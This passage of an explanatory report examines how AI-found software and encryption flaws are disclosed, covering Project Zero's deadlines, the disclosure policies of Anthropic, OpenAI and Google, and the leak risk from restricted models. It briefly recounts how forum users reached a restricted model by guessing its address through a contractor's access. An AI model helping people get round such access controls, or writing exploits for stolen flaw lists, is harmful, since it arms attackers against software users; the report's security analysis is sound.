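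An entry on a developer's list of undisclosed flaws is less useful to a thief than one of Williams's tools, because it usually describes a flaw without including a finished exploit. Models that write exploits reduce that difference, and the developer holds the model as well as the list. Stealing the list alone gives a thief only the flaws known on that day. A thief who can use the model without its safeguards can find many of those flaws again, look for new ones and turn both into exploits, but would need to pay for the computing and sort out the false alarms. Fixing the flaws on the list helps against this thief too, because the model can't then find them again.

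Outsiders have already gained access to a restricted model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a few members of a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview since April 7, the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the group guessed the model's online address using that member's access and details of Anthropic's habits that hackers had taken from the AI training company Mercor.

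The group reportedly did not use the model for hacking. Kachwala's (2026) *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* quotes Anthropic as saying it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the company had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the group saw Anthropic's list of flaws or copied the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic can cut off someone using the model on its servers, but it couldn't take back a stolen copy.

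David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. That is a guess about what a capable spy agency would do, and he offered no evidence of a Chinese break-in. His stronger argument was that each new member made a leak more likely. About 40 companies had access at the time, which probably meant thousands of people.

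Suppose each organization has an independent chance *p* of a leak in a given year. The chance of at least one leak among *n* organizations is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were 1%, that chance would be 33% for 40 organizations and 87% for the 200 or so that had access by June. Nobody knows the real value of *p*, and it surely differs between a bank and a small nonprofit, but a large group is exposed even if each member has good security.

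The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October. The findings are spread across partners, outside firms and maintainers. A thief who broke into a partner would mostly get flaws in that partner's own software, which the partner could fix. The six outside firms that check Anthropic's findings are a bigger worry, because they hold confirmed reports on other people's code, often with working proof of the flaws. Maintainers also have copies, but usually only of reports on their own projects.

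Keeping knowledge inside the company, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done with the methods behind their encryption findings, avoids most of the copies that sharing creates, but it does not protect against insiders or a break-in at the developer. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls to protect its model weights, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems and a rule that two people must approve sensitive access. But the standard it was meeting was not designed to stop state-backed programs that target the company specifically, the kind of attacker that stole from F5.

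## Google Project Zero: a private team that set deadlines for other companies

A company that finds a flaw in someone else's product has to wait for the owner to fix it. Since 2014, Google's Project Zero team has hurried owners along by setting a disclosure deadline for the flaws it reports, after which it publishes the details whether or not a fix exists. Many of the companies that receive these reports are Google's competitors.

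### Why Google set deadlines

Google's researchers had spent more than a decade reporting flaws privately and letting vendors choose when to fix them. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019). Other organizations already used deadlines. Google (2015) defended its own by citing 45 days at CERT/CC, 90 at Yahoo and 120 at the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers. In 2010 Google had proposed 60 days for critical flaws, and in 2013 it proposed seven days for flaws that attackers were already using, as Computerworld reported.

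In July 2014 Google announced Project Zero, a full-time team that would look for software flaws. Evans (2014) wrote in the announcement that part-time research by Google staff had already led to discoveries such as Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. Evans promised that the team would report flaws only to the vendor and file every report in a database that would later become public, so anyone could see how long each vendor took. Stahie (2021), in *Google's Project Zero Changes the 90-Day Disclosure Policy*, credits the industry's 90-day disclosure custom mainly to Google's example.

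The argument for urgency is that attackers may find the same flaws as researchers. Willis (2020) wrote that the team regularly learned that attackers had exploited a flaw before its researchers found it.

### From private report to publication

Project Zero first sends the vendor a private technical report that states the deadline. Within about a week, it publicly names the vendor, the product and the dates, without technical details. The timing of those details depends on what the vendor does, under the rules in Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* and the team's list of common questions.

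| What the vendor does | When Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
| Releases a fix on day 47 | Day 77 |
| Releases a fix on day 83 | Day 113 |
| Promises a fix by day 104 and delivers it | Day 120 |
| Has no fix on day 90 and none due within 14 days | Day 90 |
| Refuses to fix the flaw | Once it refuses |
| Fixes a flaw under attack by day 7 | 30 days after the fix |
| Fixes a flaw under attack on days 8 to 10, by agreement | Day 37 |
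| Has no fix for a flaw under attack by day 7 and no extension | Day 7 |

By July 2025 Google had made exceptions to these deadlines in 10 of 2,103 cases. The best known involved Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors, for which it allowed 216 days.

The 30-day wait after a fix was added later. Until 2020 the team could publish as soon as a patch came out. Willis worried that the pressure for speed encouraged vendors to block one attack but not close variants, and some vendors complained that users had no time to install the patch. So in 2020 the team began waiting the full 90 days by default, even after an early fix, unless it agreed with the vendor to publish sooner. A vendor that finished on day 20 now had 70 days to get the patch installed. The deadline for flaws under attack remained seven days.

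Willis (2021) admitted that vendors didn't write patches noticeably faster as a result, and they still complained that details came out too early. The 2021 rules therefore gave them 90 days to write a patch and users another 30 to install it. Willis conceded that the wait would make it harder for defenders to assess the risk and detect attacks. In return, he planned to shorten both periods, perhaps to 84 and 28 days in 2022. In November 2026 the patch deadline was still 90 days.

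Project Zero introduced the early public notice in July 2025. A chip maker can finish a fix for its software long before phone makers include the fix in an update, a delay that Willis called the "upstream patch gap". He hoped the notice would prompt phone makers to ask for the fix sooner.

### Whether the deadline made vendors faster

Google reports that vendors fixed 95.5% of flaws under deadline. By July 29, 2025, Project Zero had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws and published 95 of them without a patch.

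That figure counts fixes made during the 14-day grace period, which Google introduced in February 2015. Of the 1,927 flaws since then, vendors fixed 1,629 (84.5%) by day 90 and another 238 in the grace period. Subtracting these from the lifetime totals leaves 204 earlier flaws, of which vendors fixed 169 (83%) by day 90. Vendors therefore met the 90-day deadline about as often as before, and the share of flaws published without a patch fell from 17% to 3% mainly because Google allowed two more weeks.

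Schoen (2022) published results by vendor for flaws that the team reported in 2019–2021 and vendors had since fixed. The last column below gives the average for closed reports since June 2025, with the number of reports in brackets, from Google Project Zero's public lists for 2025 and 2026. Vendors may have refused to fix the flaws in a few of those reports.

| Vendor | Flaws, 2019–2021 | Fixed by day 90 | Fixed in grace period | Fixed later | Average days | Average days since June 2025 |
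|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 84 | 87% | 8% | 5% | 69 | 52 (11) |
| Microsoft | 80 | 76% | 19% | 5% | 83 | 79 (14) |
| Google | 56 | 95% | 4% | 2% | 44 | 97 (12) |
| Linux | 25 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 25 | 21 (5) |
| Adobe | 19 | 79% | 21% | 0% | 65 | 46 (16) |
| Mozilla | 10 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 46 | – |
| Samsung | 10 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 72 | 62 (19) |
| Oracle | 7 | 43% | 0% | 57% | 109 | 36 (5) |
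| Others | 55 | 87% | 5% | 7% | 44 | 57 (12) |
| All | 346 | 85% | 10% | 5% | 61 | 61 (94) |

The average time to fix a flaw fell from 67 days for those reported in 2019 to 52 for those reported in 2021, and Schoen suspected that deadlines were part of the reason. But about two-thirds of the fall came from the smaller vendors grouped as "others", and Schoen cautioned that the team may have been studying different products. For Apple, Microsoft, Google and Linux together, weighted by their 2019 shares, the average fell only from 68 days to 62. The overall average since June 2025 is no shorter than in 2019–2021.

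Better evidence that the deadline works is that fixes often took more than six months before it was introduced. Project Zero also reports that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years and that another began releasing security updates twice as often. Microsoft appears to work to the deadline. It fixed all 12 Windows flaws on the 2025 list between day 75 and day 103, although it fixed one in eight days in October 2026.

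The deadline probably ended the longest waits but did not make vendors steadily faster afterward. Nobody has a comparison group of similar flaws that the same team reported without a deadline. Some of the gain may also have come from vendors delaying fixes for flaws that other researchers reported, since Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline.

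### Microsoft's objection

Project Zero's first big quarrel was with Microsoft. On October 13, 2014, it told Microsoft about a flaw in Windows 8.1 that let ordinary users gain an administrator's powers, according to CRN's *Microsoft Exec Scolds Google For Security Vulnerability Disclosure 'Gotcha'*. Microsoft asked Google not to publish the flaw until Microsoft's monthly patch day, January 13, 2015. Google published it two days earlier, on January 11, 90 days after reporting it.

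Chris Betz, who ran Microsoft's security response center, wrote in *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015) that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately first and the public later, on an agreed or announced schedule. Betz wanted finders to withhold the details until a fix was ready. He argued that some fixes take longer than others and that most customers can't protect themselves without one. He also thought it wrong for a company to look for flaws in a competitor's product, press for a fix by a set date and then publish something attackers could use.

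Betz added that attackers exploit almost none of the privately reported flaws before a fix comes out, and do far worse damage with flaws published early. He gave no figures, and Microsoft can count only the attacks that somebody notices. Errata Security replied in *A Call for Better Vulnerability Response* (2015) that Microsoft had forced its self-serving disclosure policy on the industry ten years earlier, when security consultancies depended on Microsoft for business.

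A month later, Google introduced the grace period, which would have covered the Windows case. Grooten (2015) called the concessions "very reasonable" in *Google relaxes disclosure policy following criticism*. Graham Cluley separately objected, in *Google says it will be (a little) less evil over vulnerability disclosure*, that Google could pressure a vendor without publishing code that demonstrates the flaw.

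Project Zero answers that its reports usually cover only one of the chain of flaws an attack needs. Anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have attacked without the report, while defenders can use the published code to test their protection. This was a good argument when writing exploits took rare skill, but it is weaker now that a model can turn browser flaws into working exploits by the dozen. An attacker no longer has to be an expert to benefit from a published report.

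### Apple and the hacked websites

Apple met its deadline but disputed how Google described the attack. In early 2019 Google's Threat Analysis Group, which tracks government-backed hackers, found websites that broke into visitors' iPhones. Beer (2019), a Project Zero researcher, wrote that the team gave Apple seven days on February 1 and that Apple released a fix on February 7. In August, Beer detailed the 14 flaws the attackers used and their apparent causes in Apple's development process, and wrote of "exploiting iPhones en masse" over at least two years.

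Apple's *A message about iOS security* (2019) objected that the attack involved fewer than a dozen websites with content related to the Uighur community and lasted about two months. Apple also said it was already fixing the flaws when Google approached it. Google stood by its findings.

Both accounts of the timing could be true. Beer inferred the two years from the iPhone software versions the exploits covered, which shows how long the group had been building exploits rather than how long these websites had been attacking people. "En masse" is harder to justify given so few sites, although Beer estimated that they received thousands of visitors a week and attacked every iPhone that visited. According to TechCentral.ie's *Apple responds to Google security vulnerabilities report* (2019), the sites also tried to exploit Google's Android, which Beer's introduction didn't mention. A finder that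 competes with the vendor can damage the vendor's reputation even when the vendor fixes everything on time.

### A Western counter-terrorism operation

In 2020 two Google teams found a group using 11 previously unknown flaws to attack iPhones, Android phones and Windows computers through infected websites. Google had the flaws fixed and published its analysis. In March 2021 *MIT Technology Review* reported that the hackers were Western government operatives running a counter-terrorism operation, and that Google's actions had ended it. Google knew who the hackers and targets were but left this out of its analysis. *Google's Project Zero Finds a Nation-State Zero-Day Operation* (Schneier, 2021) quotes the magazine as saying it was unclear whether Google had warned any government.

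Google employees disagreed about the decision, according to the magazine's account in WSWS's *Google shuts down a hacking operation* (2021). Some thought counter-terrorism should be off limits for public disclosure, while others thought the company was within its rights and had made users safer. A former US intelligence official argued that hacking under democratic oversight should be treated differently from hacking by an authoritarian state. According to the passage quoted in *Google’s top security teams unilaterally shut down a counterterrorism operation* (corbet, 2021), Google fixed the flaws anyway because it believed somebody else would eventually use them.

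The security researcher Michael Coppola later criticized Google for destroying an ally's capability on its own authority. Pixel Envy's *When Google Burned a U.S.-Allied Counterterrorism Operation* accepts that the harm could have been catastrophic, but argues that leaving a flaw open is certain to be dangerous, as WannaCry had shown. That argument supports fixing the flaws more strongly than it supports publicizing the campaign. Google could have gotten the flaws patched without disclosing the campaign, though the patches alone would still have deprived the operation of its exploits.

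The episode is also a partial exception to the team's claim that it treats every case alike. Four of the ten entries on its list of extended deadlines have the titles of Google's posts on these attacks. Google extended the normal seven-day limit to 23 days for one flaw and to between 98 and 101 days for the other three. The list includes no reasons. The delays may have protected users who hadn't updated, the operation, or both.

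### Big Sleep and the volunteers of FFmpeg

Google's AI agent Big Sleep reports flaws under the same rules. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that the agent had found about 20 flaws in several open-source projects by early August 2025. One of those projects was FFmpeg, which processes video in Chrome, Firefox and YouTube and depends almost entirely on volunteers.

One report concerned FFmpeg's code for a video format from *Rebel Assault II*, a 1995 game. FFmpeg's volunteers fixed the flaw quickly but called the report "CVE slop", according to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*. They objected that a trillion-dollar company was using AI to find problems in volunteers' code without supplying the fixes. WLUG's *FFmpeg To Google* summarizes their demand that Google either fund the project or stop burdening it with reports. The public notice in the first week made matters worse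 because outsiders could now see the deadline approaching.

The flaw could still matter even though the game is old, because an attacker can send a file in an obsolete format to any program that still opens it. Project Zero also says that its researchers often suggest patches and are always available to help. But a deadline works by making a company move money and staff to security, and volunteers have no money or staff to move. Niedermayer (2025), an FFmpeg developer, had written in August that 17 security flaws found by Google's older fuzzing service were still open and that Big Sleep's reports were now arriving too. Niedermayer gave the steady stream of reports as one reason the next release was late.

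A well-funded company can use AI findings to fix many bugs in its software. SecurityWeek reported in July 2026 that two releases of Google's Chrome browser had fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 releases combined, after Google had its Gemini model search the code.

### What carries over to AI developers

Project Zero had power over vendors partly because its researchers were skilled enough that vendors trusted their reports, and partly because it had a record of publishing when deadlines expired. Google could also afford to pay experts to study other companies' products full time, and it didn't depend on those companies for income, unlike the consultancies that had once depended on Microsoft. AI developers have the skill and the money, but their independence is less certain. Anthropic, for example, counts Apple, Google and Microsoft among its partners in Project Glasswing,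 so it would risk more in a public fight with them.

Project Zero's rules also apply to Google. Only the Project Zero team normally sees its reports on other companies' software before publication, so Google's products get no head start. Flaws in Google's products go on the same public list. On November 3, 2026, five of the six overdue reports that Project Zero listed were for Android and Google's Pixel phones. Two had been open for 231 days. This is embarrassing for Google, but it makes the team's claim to fairness believable. Anthropic and OpenAI have much less software of their own that is widely used, so a strict deadline would be little burden to them and their restraint would be harder to test.

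The largest difference is in the number of flaws. Project Zero defends publishing unfixed flaws on the ground that there are very few of them, 95 in eleven years. Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,596 reports by May 22, 2026, and the 90-day deadline had passed for all of them by November 2. Even if all 629 known fixes were for flaws in those reports, about 970 reports would still have been open. If half of those were false alarms or had unnoticed fixes, publishing the rest would still have exposed five times as many unfixed flaws as Project Zero has in its history, many of them in projects whose volunteers couldn't have responded any faster.

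## The rules AI developers set themselves for disclosing flaws

In November 2026 Google and Anthropic decided to give vendors and maintainers less time to fix flaws before disclosure, despite the risk of exposing more unfixed ones. The deadline set by Google's Project Zero will fall from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's will fall from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws it reports from January 1, 2027. OpenAI has no deadline. All three companies wrote their own rules and can change them.

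### Anthropic's deadlines and exceptions

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of publishing details 30 days after the company reports a critical or high-severity flaw and 45 days after it reports any other. If a patch comes out sooner, the company aims to publish them then. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. For a flaw that attackers are already using, the target is seven days, and a maintainer who is working on a fix can ask for another seven.

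If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator, and it still publishes when the deadline runs out. Once a patch exists, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details, so users have time to install the patch. These two periods used to be 30 and 45 days, respectively.

Garrity complained in June that the policy contradicted itself, because under one sentence Anthropic would publish when a patch came out and under another it would wait until later. The new version keeps both sentences but shortens the time periods in them. The two are compatible if Anthropic announces a flaw when the patch comes out and publishes the technical report later. In the FreeBSD case, it discussed the flaw publicly 12 days after the patch and published its original report 68 days after the patch.

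The 30-day deadline will apply to fewer flaws than Claude rates as serious, because Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer on severity, and maintainers rate far fewer flaws as serious. A maintainer who lowers a flaw's rating to medium gets 15 more days.

A potentially larger exception covers findings that no human has reviewed. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) excludes these findings, including those from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects, from the new deadlines. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, noted that the company had not said which deadline applies to them. By November 2, 63% of Anthropic's reports had gone to maintainers without an outside firm's check. Anthropic's own staff may have reviewed some of these reports, but if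 they reviewed few and the pattern continues, the new deadlines will cover only a minority of the flaws Anthropic reports.

Anthropic can set aside any of the deadlines for "a compelling security-related reason" or when a fix is exceptionally complex. It will also negotiate the timing for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard.

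Anthropic's disclosure policy covers open-source software and closed-source software that the company is authorized to test. Anthropic makes no commitment in the policy about whether or when it would report flaws it found in other closed-source software.

### OpenAI's open-ended policy

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (September 22, 2025) covers both open-source and commercial software, including products OpenAI uses, and has no authorization clause. A security engineer reviews each report before OpenAI sends it privately to the vendor or maintainer. OpenAI does "not commit to strict publication timelines" and usually publishes only with the recipient's consent.

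OpenAI may publish a flaw without consent if attackers are using it, if the recipient can't be reached or seems unlikely to act, or if the law requires publication. It may also publish when doing so is essential to protect OpenAI, its users, other people or the public interest. In some circumstances it may tell bodies such as CISA as well as, or instead of, the software's owner. These exceptions are so broad that a maintainer can't use them to predict what OpenAI will do.

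OpenAI's disclosure team also checks whether the company uses the affected software and, if so, brings in the relevant staff. This is sensible security, but it lets OpenAI protect itself before other users know of the flaw. Google's Project Zero normally keeps its reports from the rest of the company for this reason. Anthropic's policy has no clause on the matter.

In June 2025 OpenAI said it had left the timing of disclosure open because it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix well. Anthropic and Google have since drawn the opposite conclusion from the same trend, reasoning that other people's models will find those bugs too.

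A recent case supports them. Calif, a security company, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The security company Wiz independently found the same flaw and a related one. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes the five-stage process that OpenAI proposed in October after two months of work on these flaws:

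1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix, then use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Selected organizations prepare. A hosting company might test a temporary defense, for example.
3. Responders tell governments. For PHP these included the White House's Super Intelligence Force, CISA and international partners.
4. Maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
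5. After the patch comes out, responders publish guidance and help people install it.

Maintainers decide which organizations learn of a flaw early, based on whom each organization protects, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep the flaw secret. OpenAI did not set a length for the process and asked maintainers, researchers and operators how long it should be.

### Google's fixed publication date

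On November 13, 2026, Google replaced Project Zero's disclosure rules with a much simpler one. Under this rule, which Silvanovich (2026) calls "Full X" in *Policy and Disclosure*, the team publishes a flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. X is 90 until February 2027. The new rule drops the 14-day grace period and the 30-day wait after a patch.

Project Zero publishes on a fixed date partly because it now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it can no longer negotiate with the vendor over each one. The fixed date means it doesn't have to decide whether a fix is good enough before it publishes.

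Silvanovich also argues that waiting after a patch creates "a false sense of secrecy", because attackers can use AI to work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately. The FreeBSD case supports this, since outsiders had an exploit within 12 days. Anthropic's 30-day wait may still slow less capable attackers. Google's rule will also leave a long gap for vendors who patch quickly, because a vendor that patches on day 10 still has 80 days before publication under the current deadline.

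Unlike Anthropic, Project Zero gives every flaw the same deadline. Silvanovich defends this by arguing that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. That is true, but a maintainer with a hundred reports has to choose which flaws to fix first, and the harm each could do matters to that choice.

Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the seven-day limit for flaws that are already being exploited and allows rare exceptions where publication would probably cause very widespread harm. Google concedes that seven days may be too short for some vendors to update a product, but considers it long enough to publish advice, such as to turn off a service.

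Microsoft objected to Google's fixed disclosure deadlines in 2015, but in June 2026 both companies became founding members of Akrites, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and others. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), this Linux Foundation project gives critical open-source projects a shared security response team and one standard disclosure process.

### One flaw under three policies

Suppose each company finds the same high-severity flaw in an open-source program and reports it on March 1, 2027, when Project Zero's deadline will be 60 days.

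| Event | Anthropic | Project Zero | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maintainer gets a private report | March 1 | March 1 | March 1 |
| The public learns that the program has a flaw, if a patch comes out on March 21 | March 21 | About March 8 | March 21 |
| Full details come out, if there is a patch on March 21 | About April 20 | April 30 | No set date |
| Details come out, if there is no patch | March 31, or April 14 with an extension | April 30 | No set date |
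| Details come out, if attackers are using the flaw and there is no patch | March 8, or March 15 with an extension | March 8 | No set date |

Project Zero's early date is for the notice that names the product but doesn't describe the flaw. Most defenders would learn the details when the public and attackers did. If the flaw were critical and affected many products, OpenAI's October process would warn some defenders earlier, on a date the maintainer chose. If the maintainer ignored Anthropic's report, an outside coordinator might hear of the flaw around March 16.

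These dates all depend on when the company sends its report. None of the three policies limits how long a company can know about a flaw before reporting it, although Anthropic aims to notify maintainers "as soon as possible". The confirmed flaws that Anthropic has yet to report therefore have no deadline. Anthropic also agrees on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch of findings, which eases the maintainers' workload but keeps the remaining flaws secret for longer.

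### What Glasswing partners could tell others

Project Glasswing's partners worked under separate confidentiality terms, which at first required them to keep their findings inside the program, according to Quartz (2026). Tech Brew, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the partners had asked for confidentiality. Secrecy causes little trouble when a company is fixing its own product. But if a partner found a flaw in code that many companies share, the terms as reported would have kept it from warning the other companies directly.

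Anthropic loosened the terms in May 2026. Partners can now share findings with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, the media and the public (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*). They must still follow the usual norms of responsible disclosure. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had adapted the terms as the program matured.

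That month Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks. The new terms largely meet this objection, but a partner can still choose to keep a finding to itself. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports another complaint, that the 40 to 50 organizations in the program still learned of dangers before everyone else. Anthropic intended this head start to let them fix flaws before attackers had similar models.

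### Deadlines that passed without publication

Anthropic's ledger lets outsiders check some of the company's conduct. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash commitment, a digital fingerprint of the secret details. Once it publishes the details, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and see whether the details have changed. The fingerprint is weaker evidence of timing, because Anthropic takes the date from its own records and sometimes computes the fingerprint after that date.

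In June, Garrity used the ledger to show that ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without being published. Another 168 would reach it within a month, and he called that month the real test of whether Anthropic would follow its policy.

On November 16 Anthropic acknowledged that it still hadn't published some high- and critical-severity reports that were past the deadline, but it didn't say how many. It gave the maintainers 30 more days, until mid-December at the earliest, after which it would publish the reports on its dashboard. Zorz pointed out that these flaws had already outlasted a 90-day deadline.

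Anthropic may not have broken its policy, since the deadlines are targets with many exceptions. It also had a good reason not to publish, because doing so would have told attackers about flaws that users couldn't fix. But maintainers hurry to meet a deadline only if they expect the finder to keep to it, and for months Anthropic let its deadlines pass without a public explanation.

### Whether maintainers can meet a 30-day deadline

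The case for a shorter deadline is that flaws don't stay secret as long as they used to. Anthropic reports that different parties are independently finding the same flaws more often, though it gives no figures. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes a similar argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit before the official announcement.

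At ten times the 2017 rates, the rediscovery model puts the chance that somebody else finds a given flaw at roughly 5% to 17% within 30 days and 13% to 42% within 90 days. Publishing an unfixed flaw on day 30 raises that chance to 100%. So a shorter deadline helps users only if it gets enough flaws fixed sooner to make up for the ones it exposes.

That is far from certain. The reports Project Zero has closed since June 2025 took an average of 61 days, and many of the vendors involved have paid security teams. Anthropic's figure of two weeks for serious flaws is more encouraging, but it leaves out flaws that nobody had fixed.

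Silvanovich reports that vendors raised three objections when Google consulted them. They said that a sudden change could expose users while companies were still improving their processes, that staff might fix a minor flaw with a deadline before a more serious one that had none, and that vendors unable to meet the deadline might stop trying. Google responded by phasing in the change. Anthropic gave six weeks' notice. It will apply a 30-day deadline to open-source projects, many of them run by volunteers, a year before Google applies one to large companies, although Anthropic's extensions and exceptions reduce the difference.

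Hurried patches can also do damage. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) lists outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the NSA and the Federal Aviation Administration within about a week in November, and cites reporting that suggests the rush to patch was a cause. *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026), published by the Linux company Red Hat, argues that AI's speed should not override a process that depends on people and trust.

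Maintainers' more basic problem is the number of reports. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a "firehose of security findings" that already-stretched maintainers have to sort through. Trail of Bits is a security company that works with OpenAI on open-source software, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. But maintainers' own organizations describe the strain too. In August, the PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) addressed readers who might feel overwhelmed by a security report and reassured them that "a report is not a breach".

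OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a program that makes the finder do more of the work. Trail of Bits engineers check every finding, remove duplicates, correct severity ratings and write patches, while maintainers decide which patches to use and how to handle disclosure. In the first week, the engineers found hundreds of bugs and submitted 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects. Anthropic also supplies a patch where it can, and offers maintainers free access to its models. This makes a 30-day deadline more realistic, but maintainers still have to check that a stranger's patch doesn't break their software.

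### What binds the companies

Very few of these rules are binding. Anthropic's policy mostly lists things it "aims" to do or "generally" does. OpenAI reserves the right to deviate from its policy and states that the policy creates no contract and gives nobody any rights or grounds to rely on it. A maintainer who has planned a release around either policy would have trouble holding the company to it. Contracts such as the Glasswing terms bind the parties but do little for maintainers and users who never signed them. Otherwise, only general law and concern for their reputations constrain the companies.

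Reputation matters more for a company that publishes deadlines and dates. Garrity could show that Anthropic was late because Anthropic had published both. OpenAI has not promised a date for publishing a flaw, so nobody can show that it missed one.

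## Weaknesses in encryption, reported to the government before the public

AI developers' disclosure rules are written for flaws that somebody can fix. For example, FreeBSD's developers fixed a flaw in their operating system in a week by checking the length of a message. But in 2026 AI models also found weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption, which no maintainer can correct. Anthropic published two of these findings. Anthropic and OpenAI reported others to the US government, and neither company has told the public which encryption methods those weaknesses affect.

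### Why nobody can patch a mathematical weakness

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Most secure internet connections start with public-key cryptography, in which each user has a private key and a public key that anyone can see. Calculating the public key from the private one is easy, but calculating the private key from the public one should take impossibly long. In RSA, one common method, an attacker would have to find two large prime numbers from their product. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the attacker would have to work out how many times a point on a curve was added to itself. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or authorized a payment, rely on the same mathematics.

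Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, but cryptographers trust them because decades of attempts to solve them quickly have failed. A method has *n* bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^*n* steps. For an elliptic curve with 256-bit keys, the best published attack takes about 2^128 steps, so a machine that did a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years. A new attack that took 2^100 steps would reduce that to 40,000 years, and one that took 2^64 steps would reduce it to 18 seconds. Cryptographers might call the curve broken in both cases, but only the second attack would be practical.

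A programming mistake usually affects one program, and the finder can report it to whoever maintains that program. A weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method affects every program that uses the method, even if the programmers made no mistakes. NIST, which sets the US civilian encryption standards, can withdraw a method but can't repair it. If it withdraws one, everyone who uses that method has to switch to another, and some have to replace hardware.

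The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer standards that use different mathematics and should withstand quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 gave US agencies until 2035 to finish switching, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Even a fast switch can't protect messages that someone has already recorded, and the NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later.

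### Two findings that Anthropic published

Anthropic announced the first on July 28, 2026, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for post-quantum signatures. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. In the example above, that would cut the time to break a 128-bit key from 11 trillion years to 18 seconds. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Finding the attack took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. PostQuantum.com reported that HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement. They could act quickly because nobody had deployed it.

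The second finding concerned lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and the lattices used here have hundreds of dimensions. To break the encryption, an attacker has to solve a problem such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position. The standards use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns keep the keys small but might also help an attacker.

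On November 30 Anthropic published papers on a theoretical attack that its unreleased models had found. It had first shown the results to the US government and the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a group of outside cryptographers. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that outside experts judged the work interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. Anthropic also saw no practical consequences for today's systems, but said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

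The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda found the papers reassuring. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), he argued that AI developers were evidently looking for attacks on the post-quantum standards, and that this theoretical attack was the best they had found. That inference holds only if developers publish their best attacks. He wrote this on December 2, the same day the government revealed that AI companies had privately reported other discoveries.

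### The findings that the companies withheld

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes private conversations that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

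The government asked the companies to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China could steal it. VandeHei wasn't sure that all the companies had paused. A Reuters report, carried the next day in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed sources who said that all three had. Anthropic paused in October and Google in November, so the government probably knew of some of the findings by October. The companies are withholding the exact dates of discovery.

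The public learned of the findings in stages during the first week of December.

| Date | Who made the statement | What they disclosed | What they left out |
|---|---|---|---|
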